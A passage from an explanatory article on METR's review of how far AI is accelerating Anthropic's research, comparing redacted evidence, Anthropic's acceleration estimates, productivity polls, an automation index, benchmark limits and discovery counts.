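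METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against Lambert's and Naam's views, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

#### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for such an important question.

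Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His argument is reasonable for technical details but harder to apply to an estimate of the speed of progress. In either case, the public has to rely on METR's account of the redacted parts.

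### Why Anthropic's own figures differ

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa says that in a private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private indicators. In September Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration, and it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, according to thezvi.

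These figures are closer than they look. The best estimate of 1.97 and METR's 1.9 are both below two, but either could be described as "about two". The estimates also cover different periods, because METR included models that Anthropic finished after its August report. Whether an acceleration counts as sustained depends on how long it has to last, and a faster trend that began in October 2025 has lasted only a year.

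Whether the figure is "below two" or "about two" can still affect policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, rather than the speed of that research. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The index can rise without research speeding up if Claude takes over tasks that weren't causing delays. Research can also speed up while the index stays low, if people lead every project but finish sooner with Claude's help. METR's interviews suggest that most of the speed-up so far has come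 from this kind of assistance.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows that even a smaller claim is demanding. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

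| Measure at Anthropic | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AECI growth | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Benchmark progress since October 2025 |
| Merged code | 8 times the earlier amount | Code per engineer per day |
| Slack polls | About 12 times | Employees' impressions of their own productivity |
| R&D Automation Index | 26%, up from under 1% | Share of research that Claude leads |

All four results could be correct. A researcher who writes code eight times as fast may feel 12 times as productive on a good day and still wait just as long for a training run. Only the first row measures how fast the models themselves improve, and it uses benchmarks.

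### Acceleration measured without benchmarks

The best estimate of acceleration therefore has the same weakness as the outer loops it is meant to monitor. If Anthropic trains its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, the index will rise faster than the models' ability to do other work. The acceleration METR found may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, a caveat that Chan and Huamani also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which leaves less room to measure further gains. But METR found evidence that the index has at times understated growth in real-world impact, so the error could go in either direction.

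METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon tests, including some work that is harder to grade. Models continued to improve exponentially on some measures but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

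The first of these failures matters most for self-improvement because, when a loop's goal has no good score, someone has to design one. If models can't yet do that, people have to, and evaluation design becomes part of the 20% that stays slow. However, these results describe current models. They don't show how fast models' judgement is improving, and a task that every model fails can't measure progress until one starts to succeed.

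Another approach is to count what people and AI systems discover. In an August 2026 note for METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have increased the rate. Contamination is much less of a problem than with benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised a security flaw that nobody had found before. A new discovery also has some value beyond the test.

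Discovery counts can also mislead. If cheap AI tools lead more people to search for security flaws, the count will rise even if each search is no more effective. A list may also give a minor flaw the same weight as a major one. And a single much better model could raise the rate of discovery even if the time between models isn't shrinking. Results in Cunningham and Rush's three fields are also unusually easy to verify, since others can reproduce a security flaw, check a proof or time an algorithm. An acceleration there would show that progress extends beyond benchmarks, but it would be weak evidence about work that nobody knows how to score.
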